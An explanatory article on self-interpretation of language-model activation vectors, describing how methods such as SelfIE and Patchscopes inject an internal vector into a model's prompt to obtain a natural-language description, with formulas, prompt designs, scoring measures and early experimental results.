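# Self-interpreting embeddings: having a language model describe its own activation vectors

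## What are activation vectors, and why ask the model to read its own?

Self-interpretation of embeddings is a method for finding out what a language model's internal states represent. A researcher copies one internal state out of the model while it processes a text, puts the copy into the same model's input in place of a word, and asks what that word means. The model answers in ordinary sentences. The name comes from Chen, Vondrick and Mao's *SelfIE* (2024), and the method belongs to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. In its basic form, the method needs no labelled examples or list of things to look for, but it is hard to know when to believe the answer.

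### From a sentence to a vector

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021, has a vocabulary of 50,400 tokens. One example input, from *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), is "Madison Square Garden is located in". If we treat each word as one token for simplicity, the model begins by looking up a list of 4,096 numbers, called a token embedding, for each of the six tokens. The embedding depends only on the token, so "Garden" starts with the same numbers here as in the name of a plant shop.

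The six lists then pass through 28 layers, each of which has two parts. The attention part moves information from earlier positions to later ones. The other part, a small network with the name multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the list that is already there, so that after layer $\ell$ the list at a given position is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k),$$

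where $h_0$ is the token embedding and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the contributions of attention and the MLP in layer $k$. (The formula leaves out normalisation, a rescaling step in each layer.) Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all layers exchange information through it. They prefer the term to "embedding", which many papers use for the same thing, because the numbers at one position often carry information about other tokens.

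An activation vector is the list of numbers at one layer for one token position. The six-word prompt produces 168 of them in the residual stream, one for each position after each layer. In large models, a single vector can contain tens of thousands of numbers.

The vector at the last position starts out representing only the word "in". Attention adds information about the earlier words, and by the last layer the vector has to contain enough information to predict the right next token. A final matrix, the unembedding, turns it into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and "New" scores highest. The model appends "New", runs again and produces "York", then "City". So somewhere between the first layer and the last, the vector at "in" changed from representing a preposition to representing New York. We can't tell where this happened, or what else the vector holds by then, by looking at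 its 4,096 numbers.

Studying the numbers in a vector one at a time doesn't help either. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that acts on it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Any meaning is in directions and combinations of numbers, so a method for reading a vector has to find those.

### Older ways to read a vector

The most common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier. A researcher collects activation vectors from many texts, labels each one with the property of interest (such as whether the text mentions a city), and fits a set of weights that predicts the label from the vector. A probe takes little compute, but every new question requires a new labelled set, and the possible answers have to be fixed beforehand. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) compared their method with probes in *Patchscopes*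 and had to drop every task with fewer than 15 examples, because that was too few to train a probe.

The logit lens, a technique from 2020, needs no training. It applies the unembedding matrix to a vector from the middle of the model, skipping the remaining layers, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. On the Madison Square Garden prompt, it might show the layer at which "New" reaches the top. The output is a ranking of single tokens, so it can't convey anything that takes a sentence to express, and it is biased towards tokens likely to come next in the text. The technique also assumes that vectors in the middle of the model have the same format as vectors at the end, which fails badly for some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two open models, and proposed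 a learned correction for each layer. The corrected version is more reliable but still returns a ranking of tokens.

A more elaborate route starts by taking the vector apart. Many researchers think that models represent more concepts than a vector has numbers, by letting concepts share space. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that tries to undo the mixing. It learns to rebuild activation vectors as

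$$h \approx \sum_i z_i d_i,$$

where the $d_i$ are directions from a very large dictionary and almost all the weights $z_i$ are zero. One SAE for Google's model Gemma 2 9B has 131,000 directions, of which fewer than 60 are active at a time. Each direction is an SAE feature. The approach presupposes that concepts correspond to straight directions, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, treat as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

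Training an SAE yields directions without names. Automatic interpretation, or auto-interp, names them by having a separate language model read passages that activate a feature and describe what they have in common. The approach goes back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), which applied it to neurons, the individual units of a network. GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, then used only that explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each token of a text. The explanation's score measured how well the predictions matched the true responses. Just over 1,000 neurons, roughly one in 300, had explanations that scored 0.8 or more, and OpenAI wrote that the vast majority scored poorly. The same basic method is still used for SAE features. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026)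 describes the typical result as a label of 10 to 20 tokens, which the labelling model then has to validate by the same kind of prediction.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) give the clearest account of what such labels require, in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran the subject model (the model under study) over 10 million tokens of text and recorded which features were active where. For each feature, they showed 40 passages of 32 tokens to a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. This costs an estimated $200 per million features, but finding enough passages that activate a feature can be difficult. In the 131,000-feature SAE, an average of 30% of features per layer fired fewer than 200 times over the whole sample, and 15% never fired, so there were no such passages to show the labelling model. Using longer passages reduced the share that never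 fired to 5%.

Labels of this kind also describe the text that activates a feature, which may differ from what the feature does. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. A single vector from one prompt also doesn't come with a collection of passages to describe. An SAE can split the vector into features that already have labels, but someone still has to piece together a few dozen fragments.

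### Putting the vector where a word belongs

A language model already turns vectors like these into text whenever it runs, and self-interpretation uses this ability. For example, a researcher gives the subject model the source prompt "Alexander the Great" and copies the activation vector at the last token, "Great", from some layer. The researcher then gives the model the interpretation prompt "What is the meaning of X?", where X is a placeholder token. While the model processes this prompt, the researcher replaces its internal vector at X with the copy, a step called injection or patching. The model then runs as usual and writes an answer. The model that receives the vector is called the reader, and here it is the subject model itself. The interpretation prompt doesn't mention Alexander the Great, so if the answer is about him, that information must have come from the injected vector.

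Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried the name "Alexander the Great" on Pythia 12B, an open model, with a prompt that listed other names and their descriptions before the placeholder. The vector from layer 1 produced a description of Great Britain, those from layers 2 to 4 produced text about the Wall Street crash and the Great Depression, and the one from layer 5 produced a description of an ancient Greek ruler. The vector at first represents only the word "Great", then takes in information from the neighbouring words over several layers. Someone building a probe for Alexander would be unlikely to include the Great Depression among the possible answers.

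Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) introduced the question about meaning in *Self-explaining SAE features*. They injected the directions of SAE features in place of activation vectors, which is possible because both have the same number of entries. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) uses a close variant that also begins the reply with "The meaning of X is" and has the model complete it. The method is attractive for SAE features because it doesn't require collecting passages or running a second model. Paulo and colleagues mention it as a potentially cheaper form of auto-interp.

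Researchers began moving vectors between prompts slightly before they began asking models to describe them. *Future Lens* (Pal et al., November 2023) tested whether a single vector holds information about tokens beyond the next one. Pal and colleagues took the vector at "in" from the Madison Square Garden prompt and put it at the last position of an unrelated text, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", at the same layer. If the model then wrote "New York City", the vector must have held information about more than "New". They tested four handwritten prompts and a trained prompt of ten vectors, which they optimised separately for each layer. The trained prompt did best, recovering the model's own later tokens more than 48% of the time at some layers, compared with 20.1% for guessing each token from the one before it. The test included only places where the model predicted the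 next token correctly, so the 48% figure is probably somewhat high.

The output in those experiments was still a continuation of the source text. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun et al., January 2024) and *SelfIE* (Chen et al., March 2024) asked for open-ended descriptions instead. A language model can repeat or summarise a message without special training, so *SelfIE* puts the vector where the message would be. *Patchscopes* sets out a general scheme that includes *Future Lens* and the logit lens as special cases.

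In principle the reader could be any language model. Using the subject model is practical because its layers already work with vectors in this format, whereas Ghandeharioun and colleagues had to learn a translation before they could move vectors into a larger model. Some researchers also propose the privileged access hypothesis, a stronger claim that a model can reach facts about its own computation which an outside observer cannot reliably recover from its behaviour. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) supports this hypothesis. It found that, after some training for the task, models explained themselves better than other models could explain them, even when the others were more capable. Barez and colleagues also cite contrary evidence that models predicted their own sampling temperature (a setting for how random their output is) no better than they predicted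 that of other models. They conclude that privileged access is possible for certain tasks but that nobody should rely on it in general.

### Decodable, used and faithfully reported

Treating the reader's answer "an ancient Greek ruler" as an accurate report that the subject model was thinking about Alexander involves several claims. Evidence for one of them may not support the others.

Information is decodable from a vector if some procedure can recover it. An accurate probe suggests that it is, and so does a correct answer from the reader. But a powerful procedure may supply part of the result itself. Researchers check probes for this by training a second probe on random labels. If it scores almost as well, the first probe's accuracy is weak evidence about the vector. A reader is a whole language model, far more powerful than a linear probe. Ghandeharioun and colleagues write that the layers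 after the injection can add information, so a correct answer shows only that those layers can get the information out of the vector, not that the vector stores all of it. Suppose the injected vector comes from "United States" and the prompt is "The largest city in X". If the model answers "New York City", the vector may hold only the country, because the later layers can supply the city.

Information is used if the subject model's behaviour depends on it. Barez and colleagues note that a vector can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer draws on. To find out, one has to intervene. Amnesic probing, for example, takes the direction $w$ that a probe has found and removes it from the vector,

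$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

after which the model continues with $\tilde{h}$. If its performance drops, that is evidence of use. If nothing changes, the question stays open, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Plausible labels can do badly on tests of this sort. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined GPT-4's neuron explanations and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates and little causal effect.

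A description of a vector is faithful if the vector supports it. Chen and colleagues give the example of a reader that writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The vector may contain that whole thought, or it may contain only Mount Everest, with the reader adding the rest because sentences about Mount Everest often continue that way. In the second case the part about tourists is confabulation, a fluent description that the injected vector does not support. Checking it against an encyclopedia would not expose the confabulation, because the statement is true. A reader can also faithfully describe something that the subject model never uses.

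A subtler problem is text inversion, in which the reader recovers the source prompt from the vector and bases its answer on that prompt. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found this problem severe and widespread among models trained to describe activations. It would do no harm in the "Alexander the Great" example. It matters when we want to know whether a model is holding back something its prompt does not reveal, because anyone with a copy of the prompt could have made the reader's guess.

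## How is a vector put into the model's input, step by step?

Reading a vector takes two runs of a language model. One run processes the source prompt and supplies the vector. The other processes the interpretation prompt, with the vector in the placeholder's position, and produces the description. If $h_i^\ell$ stands for the activation vector after layer $\ell$ at token position $i$, the procedure that Chen and colleagues use in *SelfIE* goes like this:

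1. Run the subject model on the source prompt, for example "Alexander the Great", and save $h_i^\ell$ for the layer and position of interest.
2. Write an interpretation prompt with a placeholder token at position $s$, for example "[X] Please repeat the previous message".
3. Run the reader on this prompt up to layer $k$ without changing anything.
4. Overwrite the reader's vector at position $s$ with the saved vector.
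5. Run the remaining layers and pick the next token from the scores at the last position.
6. Append that token and return to step 3, until the description is complete.

With a bar over everything that belongs to the second run, the steps that matter are

$$\bar h^0 = E I, \qquad \bar h_s^k \leftarrow h_i^\ell, \qquad \bar y = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U \bar h^L).$$

Here $I$ is the interpretation prompt, $E$ looks up the token embeddings, $L$ is the number of layers and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, so $\bar y$ holds the probability of every possible next token. The overwrite in the middle is the only step that differs from ordinary text generation.

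After the overwrite, layer $k+1$ and every layer above it add their outputs to the injected vector. When the placeholder comes before the request, as it does here, the vector is also at a different position from the one that predicts the next token, so attention has to move its contents there, which takes some layers.

Chen and colleagues ran most of their experiments on LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, an 80-layer chat model from Meta. In their standard prompt, the user's message is just the placeholder repeated five times, and the model's reply already begins "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". They put the same vector over all five copies at $k = 3$, which leaves 77 layers to process it. Most later prompts also supply the start of the reply. Without this opening, a chat model that received five meaningless tokens might well reply by asking what the user meant.

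### Keeping the vector in place while the model writes

In the simplest implementation, the reader model processes the whole text again for each new token, so the code has to overwrite the placeholder "X" with the vector in every run. If it did this only once, the first word of the description would depend on the vector, but later runs would process an ordinary "X", and the model would continue from its own first word without access to the vector.

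Most software avoids the repeated work with a key-value cache. In every layer, attention computes a key and a value for each token position. For a later position, it compares that position's query with the keys of the positions before it, then mixes their values, weighting each by how well its key matches. Because a token can draw only on the tokens before it, its keys and values never change once the model has processed it. Hugging Face's documentation page *Caching* describes how its software library stores the keys and values layer by layer, so that each further step processes only the newest token.

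With a cache, one overwrite is enough. While the reader processes the interpretation prompt, it computes the placeholder's keys and values in layers $k+1$ to $L$ from the injected vector and caches them. It then uses these cached values for every token it generates. Repeating the overwrite can corrupt the output, because each pass after the first contains only the newest token, and a program that kept overwriting "the first position" would overwrite that token's activation.

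The same persistence causes problems in activation steering, where a researcher adds a direction to the residual stream during generation to change how a model behaves. *Improving Activation Steering* (2026) reports that the model reuses the steered tokens' altered states from the cache, which makes long conversations less coherent from turn to turn. Self-interpretation relies on this persistence, but it alters only the placeholder positions.

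The cache also keeps unwanted information from the placeholder. In layers 1 to $k$, the placeholder's keys and values come from the ordinary token "X", since the overwrite hasn't happened yet, and later tokens read those too. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this contamination, and suspect it affected one of their own results. They took vectors from a model's first ten layers, injected each at the layer it came from, and compared the descriptions with Wikipedia. The similarity rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell, possibly because each later injection left more keys and values from "X" in the cache. A comment under the post by Kharlapenko and colleagues may describe the same problem. When the injected vector was strong, the explanations drifted towards letters and characters, as if the model were defining the letter X. They became more consistent once the commenter shortened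 the prompt and replaced X with a token that stands for unreadable text. This was one person's trial on a few features, but it is easy to repeat.

### One notation for many methods

Ghandeharioun and colleagues describe the whole family of such experiments with nine settings. Four of them, $(S, i, \mathcal{M}, \ell)$, say where the vector comes from: the source prompt, the token position, the subject model and the layer. The other five, $(T, i^*, f, \mathcal{M}^*, \ell^*)$, say where it goes: the interpretation prompt, the placeholder's position, a function applied to the vector on the way, the reader and the injection layer. Injection is then

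$$\bar h_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^\ell),$$

and the $s$ and $k$ of the procedure above are $i^*$ and $\ell^*$.

In the simplest case, $f$ is the identity function, which leaves the vector unchanged. It can also multiply the vector by a scale or apply a learned correction. When the reader and the subject model have vectors of different lengths, $f$ must convert the subject's vector to the reader's length. For example, if Vicuna 13B is the reader and Vicuna 7B is the subject, $f$ turns 4,096 numbers into 5,120.

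Ghandeharioun and colleagues give an example on Google's research blog. The source prompt $S$ starts "Patchscopes is robust. It helps interpret", the position $i$ is the word "It", and the layer $\ell$ is 4. The interpretation prompt $T$ is "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?", and the vector is inserted at the question mark. Continuing the pattern means repeating whatever is at that position, and the model writes "Patchscopes". So after four layers, the vector at "It" already held the name that the pronoun refers to.

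The logit lens, which ranks possible next tokens from a vector in the middle of the model, is one choice of these settings. Let the reader be the subject model, let $f$ be the identity, and inject at the last position of $T$ after the last layer, so that $\ell^* = L$. No attention remains after that point, so nothing else in $T$ can affect the outcome. The only step left is the unembedding,

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h_i^\ell),$$

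which is the logit lens exactly (apart from the normalisation that the formulas here leave out). $T$ can be any text at all.

We can get from there to self-interpretation by changing two settings, the layer $\ell^*$ where the vector is inserted and the prompt $T$ that receives it. Take GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and the vector after layer 14 at the last word of "Madison Square Garden is located in". With $\ell^* = 28$, the result is a ranking of next tokens. With $\ell^* = 14$ and the cat-and-hello prompt as $T$, the same vector passes through 14 more layers in the context of that prompt before the unembedding. If $T$ asks for a description instead, the model can answer in sentences.

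| Method | Interpretation prompt $T$ | Injection layer $\ell^*$ | Function $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | any text | last | identity |
| Tuned lens | any text | last | learned correction for each layer |
| Token identity (Ghandeharioun and colleagues) | repeated tokens, then the placeholder | same as $\ell$ | identity |
| Entity description (Ghandeharioun and colleagues) | names with descriptions, then the placeholder | same as $\ell$ | identity |
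| *SelfIE* | request for a summary | 3 | identity |
| Kharlapenko and colleagues | question about a word's meaning | 2 | multiplication by a scale |
| *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* | question about a word's meaning | 0 (the token embedding) | scale or learned correction |

The scheme also covers experiments that don't produce a description. Setting $f(h) = 0$ turns injection into deletion, which researchers use to test whether a model needs the information in a vector. Ghandeharioun and colleagues value the notation for making untried combinations easy to see, rather than as a contribution in itself. Their own two methods in the table came from trying such combinations.

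### Which layer, and how many vectors?

Most methods that ask for a description inject the vector at an early layer of the reader. Chen and colleagues tested the choice of layer with text-based games, in which the model had to tell from an injected vector whether, for example, a wooden door was open or closed. Accuracy was generally higher when the vector was injected before layer 20 of 80. They suggest that a vector injected later has too few layers left to reach the position where the answer is generated. Kharlapenko and colleagues use layer 2 but report that layer 0 and the input embedding also work. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* overwrites the placeholder's token embedding, which leaves no trace of the placeholder.

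In *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024) suggest starting by inserting the vector at the layer it came from when the reader and subject model are the same. They say an earlier layer may work better for open-ended descriptions, and later layers seem less useful in general. They also advise putting the placeholder late in the prompt so that fewer tokens can pick up its ordinary meaning. More complicated prompts may require testing many configurations to find one that works.

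Testing many configurations makes results look better than they would be in practice. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues measured how often GPT-J could complete "The largest city in x" and similar phrases, they tried all 28 injection layers for each vector and counted it as correctly read if any layer produced the right answer. This fairly measures whether some setting can extract the fact, but a user who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which of the 28 outputs to believe.

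A prompt can contain the same vector several times or several different vectors. *SelfIE* injects one vector at five placeholders, which adds no information but probably gives the vector more influence on the reader's output. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) injects a different vector at each placeholder, using readers trained to answer questions about vectors. For vectors from three neighbouring tokens at layer 18, the prompt contains the layer number, then three question marks as placeholders, then a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?".

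More vectors give the reader more information, but also bring it closer to having the source text. Karvonen and colleagues note that a reader given vectors from a whole passage can solve many classification tasks by text inversion, so they used single vectors in two thirds of their classification training examples. For an untrained reader too, a correct answer from one vector in the middle of a sentence is better evidence about that vector than a correct answer from fifty consecutive vectors.

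### Replacing the placeholder's vector or adding to it

The methods so far replace the placeholder's vector, so nothing of it remains at that layer. Karvonen and colleagues add the new vector to it instead, after adjusting its length. If $h$ is the reader's own vector at the placeholder and $v$ is the vector to be read, the result is

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert},$$

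where $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the length (or norm) of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing $v$ by its length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by $\lVert h \rVert$ makes it exactly as long as the vector it joins.

Here is the calculation with made-up vectors of three numbers. Let $h = (3, 4, 0)$ and $v = (0, 6, 8)$. Then $\lVert h \rVert = \sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$ and $\lVert v \rVert = \sqrt{36 + 64} = 10$. The direction of $v$ is $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$, which becomes $(0, 3, 4)$ at length 5, and

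$$h' = (3, 4, 0) + (0, 3, 4) = (3, 7, 4).$$

If $v$ were a hundred times longer, $(0, 600, 800)$, the result would still be $(3, 7, 4)$. Plain replacement would replace the reader's vector of length 5 with one of length 1,000.

Karvonen and colleagues want one reader to accept activation vectors from any layer, SAE features, and differences between two activation vectors. Norm-matching scales all of these to the same length without separate tuning, but it discards the original length of $v$. This loses nothing for an SAE feature, since only its direction matters, but for a difference between two vectors it removes the information about how large the difference is.

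They chose to add the vector because replacement caused a problem in training. With replacement, the reader's own vectors at the placeholder positions, before injection, grew during training to 20 times their normal length when injection came after the first layer, and 100,000 times when it came after the second. Addition with norm-matching fixed this. They preferred to inject after the second layer because it gave better results on Llama 3.3 70B, the largest open model they used. On two smaller models, the choice of layer made no significant difference to how well the reader fitted its training data.

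None of this is an argument against replacement when the reader is untrained, because weights that never change can't produce such growth. Replacement can also work with a trained reader. The version that Karvonen and colleagues built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 rescales the vector to a fixed length and replaces the placeholder's vector with it at layer 0. Unlike replacement, addition mixes in values from the placeholder that the reader has to ignore, such as the 3 in the first entry of $h'$ in the example above, which comes entirely from the placeholder. A trained reader can learn to ignore them, but a frozen one may treat the placeholder's contribution as part of the message.

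### The words around the placeholder

The interpretation prompt determines what kind of answer the reader can give. One common type is a request for a definition, such as Kharlapenko and colleagues' question about the meaning of X. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* uses the same question for base models, which have only been trained to continue text, and "Briefly define the word" for chat models.

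A definition can convey a word's meaning without identifying the word. Kharlapenko and colleagues had an SAE feature that was active on words beginning with "Char". The definition prompt produced explanations such as "a give or gift", presumably from "charity", which don't reveal the spelling pattern. They therefore tried a prompt that asks the model to repeat "X" four times exactly as written, with the first three repetitions already in the reply. This partly recovered the feature's spelling. Its failures are easy to recognise because the model tends to produce a blank or copy the word "repeat" from the prompt.

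The cat-and-hello prompt gets the model to repeat a token by showing it examples of repeated tokens instead of an instruction, so it also works on base models. Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared five sets of randomly chosen example tokens on LLaMA 2 13B and found that the choice made little difference. A prompt with only padding before the placeholder did worse overall, so the examples do help.

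Examples can also be used to get descriptions. The prompt behind the "Alexander the Great" result begins "Syria: Country in the Middle East, Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", continues with Samsung, and ends with the placeholder. All three examples are famous names, which suits the purpose but probably encourages the model to treat any vector as a famous name. This may partly explain why the model described Great Britain when given the layer-1 vector.

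Finally, a researcher can ask a direct question, either as a phrase to complete, such as "The official currency of x", or as a choice between fixed answers. In the text-game test, Chen and colleagues had the reply begin with a promise to choose strictly between two states, such as open and closed, and then name the object. This makes answers easy to score, but random guesses will still be right half the time. The reader may also give neither permitted answer, as LLaMA-2-Chat did in 27% of cases with 7 billion parameters, 18% with 13 billion and 4% with 70 billion. When they did give a permitted answer, the smaller models were about as accurate as the largest. A low score can therefore mean that the reader failed to follow the format, even when the vector held the answer.

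### Which words of the answer came from the vector?

Chen and colleagues use a relevancy score to tell which words of a description are likely to be confabulation. They keep the finished description fixed and compute the probability of each token twice, once with the injection and once with the ordinary placeholder in its position. The score of the token $t_n$ is the difference,

$$r_n = P(t_n \mid I, t_{<n}, h_i^\ell) - P(t_n \mid I, t_{<n}),$$

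where $t_{<n}$ stands for the words of the description before it. It lies between −1 and 1. The important detail is that both probabilities take the earlier words as given.

We can score the earlier example, "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", one phrase at a time, using invented probabilities. With the injection, the reader gives "Mount Everest" a probability of 0.80 as the start of the description. Without it, the probability is 0.05, since nothing in the prompt suggests a mountain. The score is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75, so the mention of Mount Everest came from the vector. For "popular tourist attraction", the probabilities are 0.62 with the injection and 0.60 without, so the score is 0.02. The text already contains "Mount Everest is a" by that point, and any language model might continue it that way, so this phrase probably came from the reader's general tendencies in completing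 text.

The actual score is calculated separately for each token, which can be misleading inside a name. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the 0.05 comes from a probability of 0.10 for "Mount" and 0.50 for "Everest" after "Mount", and that the injection raises these to 0.82 and 0.98. "Mount" then scores 0.72 and "Everest" only 0.48, although "Everest" is the more informative word. "Everest" scores lower because the comparison run can partly predict it from "Mount", while earlier words have less text before them to predict them from.

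A low score also doesn't prove that the vector lacks the information. Even if the vector encoded Everest's popularity with tourists, the comparison run could reach 0.60 from the preceding words alone, which would keep the score near zero. A high score shows that the word depends on the injection, but the layers above it may have contributed the fact, as they could with "New York City" and the vector for "United States".

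The score also depends on the comparison run. Barez and colleagues point out that an injected vector can push the reader's activations outside their range in training. Any such disturbance will shift the probabilities of some words, whatever the vector encodes, and the score counts that shift as relevance. Using a random vector of the same length in the comparison run, instead of the ordinary placeholder, would remove part of this effect.

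## What did the first experiments manage to read?

*SelfIE* and *Patchscopes*, the 2024 papers that introduced open-ended readings, tested models with roughly 6 to 70 billion parameters. Most of their experiments compared the reader's output with an answer the researchers already knew. The most striking examples in *SelfIE* had no known answer, so they are much harder to judge.

### The state of a door

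Chen and colleagues tested whether a vector from LLaMA-2-70B-Chat records what is happening in a story. They generated 12,900 samples with TextWorld, a program that writes simple text adventure games. Each sample has a passage of play, an object, a state the object is in at the end, and a state it isn't in. They used 3,400 samples for the test and 9,500 to train linear probes for comparison.

In one sample, the player stands in a bedroom with "a closed wooden door leading east". The source prompt contains an instruction to track the states closely, then the passage, and finally the words "wooden door". Chen and colleagues took the vector at this last mention of the door, injected it, and made the reader choose between "closed" and "open". They randomized the order of the options so that a bias toward the first one couldn't improve the results.

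The reader chose correctly in 60 to 80% of cases, and vectors from later layers gave better results. Guessing would be right half the time. If we assume that the reader either knows the state or flips a coin, an accuracy of $a$ means that it knew the state in $2a - 1$ of cases, which is only 20 to 60%. (This is rough, since a few replies named neither state and counted as wrong.)

A probe trained on 100 samples did about equally well, which is a useful result for someone with no labelled data. But the comparison isn't demanding, because this kind of probe fits a weight for every pair of entries in two long vectors, and 100 samples are very few for that. Chen and colleagues ruled out one shortcut by building the samples so that a probe given only the object's name, or only the passage, could do no better than chance. The reader therefore probably wasn't relying on doors usually being closed.

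### Readings without an answer key

The same paper has many free-form readings. In one, LLaMA was asked whether to pull a lever that would divert a runaway trolley from five people to one. It answered "Yes" when the prompt asked for one word, but "No" when the prompt asked for one word and a reason, explaining that pulling the lever would be an active decision. That explanation can't account for the "Yes", so Chen and colleagues looked at vectors from the one-word run. The layer-75 vector at the question mark produced "A lot of people would answer 'yes' to this question without hesitation". They suggest that the model may have been conforming to majority opinion.

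However, a vector from layer 76, a few tokens later, produced a line about the needs of the many outweighing the needs of the few, which is a different reason for the same answer. Either reason could also be the reader's own commentary, because people have written a lot about the trolley problem and the reader only has to recognise it. The two explanations lead to different predictions. If conformity explains the "Yes", adding that most people would refuse should change the answer. If the number of lives explains it, putting one person on each track should matter more.

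In another example, the researchers asked LLaMA about the research of Donald McQueen at Columbia, whom they had made up. LLaMA answered that he was a professor of psychiatry. At the end of the surname, the reader described a great-grandfather named John McLean, born in Inverness in 1844 (layer 45), then a Dr. McLean who studies psychedelics for post-traumatic stress (layer 50), then a Dr. McQueen who studies cannabis as a cancer treatment (layer 65). Chen and colleagues think LLaMA reached the false answer through a similar Scottish name that belongs to a doctor.

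The subject model is inventing a person here, and the reader may be inventing details too. The vector probably didn't contain the year 1844. Sampling several descriptions of the same vector would show which details recur, and comparing them with descriptions of vectors from other invented Scottish names would show which recurring details are specific to this name. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* later reported that such readings can sound sensible but be entirely made up, so it adds a trained adapter.

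Selection is also a problem. The one-word trolley prompt has about 70 tokens and the model has 80 layers, so the examples were picked from more than 5,000 vectors. The readings would be more convincing if someone who hadn't seen the model's answer could predict it from a set chosen beforehand. Chen and colleagues also used readings to choose edits to the model's weights, and one edit cut an attack prompt's success rate from 89% to 4%. This suggests that the vectors they picked out probably affect behaviour, whether or not each description is right.

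### Predicting the next token

Ghandeharioun and colleagues asked how early a model determines its next token. The correct answer is the model's own final prediction, so the test needs no human labels. They took 2,000 passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and cut them at random points. They then used the cat-and-hello prompt, the logit lens and the tuned lens to try to recover the prediction from the last position's vector at each layer of LLaMA 2 13B, Vicuna 13B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 12B.

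One measure was how often a method's top token matched the model's. The other was surprisal,

$$-\log p^L(\tilde t),$$

where $\tilde t$ is the method's top token and $p^L$ holds the model's final probabilities. It penalises a near miss less than a wild guess. If the model gives "New" a probability of 0.7 and "Manhattan" 0.2, guessing "Manhattan" costs 1.6, while guessing a token with a probability of 0.001 costs 6.9.

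From layer 10 onwards, the cat-and-hello prompt beat both lenses on both measures in all four models, with gains of up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. In the first ten layers, all three methods did poorly, with the tuned lens slightly ahead. The model is still combining the words of its input in these early layers, so there may be little to find.

The comparison favours injection in one respect. Both lenses skip the remaining layers, whereas a vector injected at layer 18 of a 40-layer model gets 22 more layers of processing. So the result shows that the remaining layers can complete the prediction without further access to the source text, but not that the prediction was already complete at layer 18. The tuned lens in this test also used a least-squares fit on 10,000 passages, which minimises the distance between vectors instead of errors in the predicted token. A different fit might have narrowed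 the gap.

### Facts about a name

The next experiment tested whether a name's vector gives access to facts about the thing it names. For each fact, such as the largest city in the United States, Ghandeharioun and colleagues found five Wikipedia passages that mention the subject. They took GPT-J's vector at the last token of the name ("States") and injected it into a phrase such as "The largest city in x". Twelve kinds of fact had enough examples to train a probe, with 1,453 examples in total. The table gives the accuracy in percent, averaged over source layers.

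| Kind of fact | Probe | Injection | Significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit, inside color | 37.4 | 38.0 | neither |
| Fruit, outside color | 35.5 | 71.0 | injection |
| Category of an object | 65.6 | 54.8 | probe |
| Solid, liquid or gas | 73.8 | 91.9 | injection |
| Task that a tool does | 10.1 | 48.1 | injection |
| Company's CEO | 5.0 | 47.8 | injection |
| Country's currency | 17.7 | 51.0 | injection |
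| Country that a food comes from | 5.1 | 63.8 | injection |
| Athlete's position | 75.9 | 72.2 | neither |
| Athlete's sport | 53.8 | 46.3 | neither |
| Company behind a product | 58.9 | 63.2 | neither |
| Star's constellation | 17.5 | 18.4 | neither |

Injection was significantly better than the probe on six of the twelve tasks and worse on one. Some of the largest gaps reflect the probe's limits more than the vector's contents. A probe can only answer with labels from its training data, and most chief executives run one company, so the right name was usually missing from its options. That is a limitation of probes, but it means the probe's 5% for CEOs isn't an estimate of what a linear method could find with enough data. Six of the twelve tasks also had fewer than 40 examples.

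The scoring also favored the readings over the probe. A reading counted as correct if injection at any layer produced the answer anywhere in 20 tokens, while the probe got a single guess. The extra attempts help most when there are few possible answers, such as solid, liquid or gas.

The pattern across layers depends less on the scoring. Injection did best with vectors from the first half of the model, and almost every case where it did worse than the probe involved a late layer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues think late vectors have shifted towards predicting the next token, which makes facts about the current name harder to extract.

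### How a name comes together

The "Alexander the Great" example comes from a study of how models combine the words of a name. Pythia 12B's vectors read first as Great Britain, then as the Great Depression, and finally as the ancient ruler at layer 5. For "Diana, Princess of Wales", Vicuna 13B's vectors read as a country at layers 1 to 3, a royal title at layers 4 and 5, and Diana herself at layer 6.

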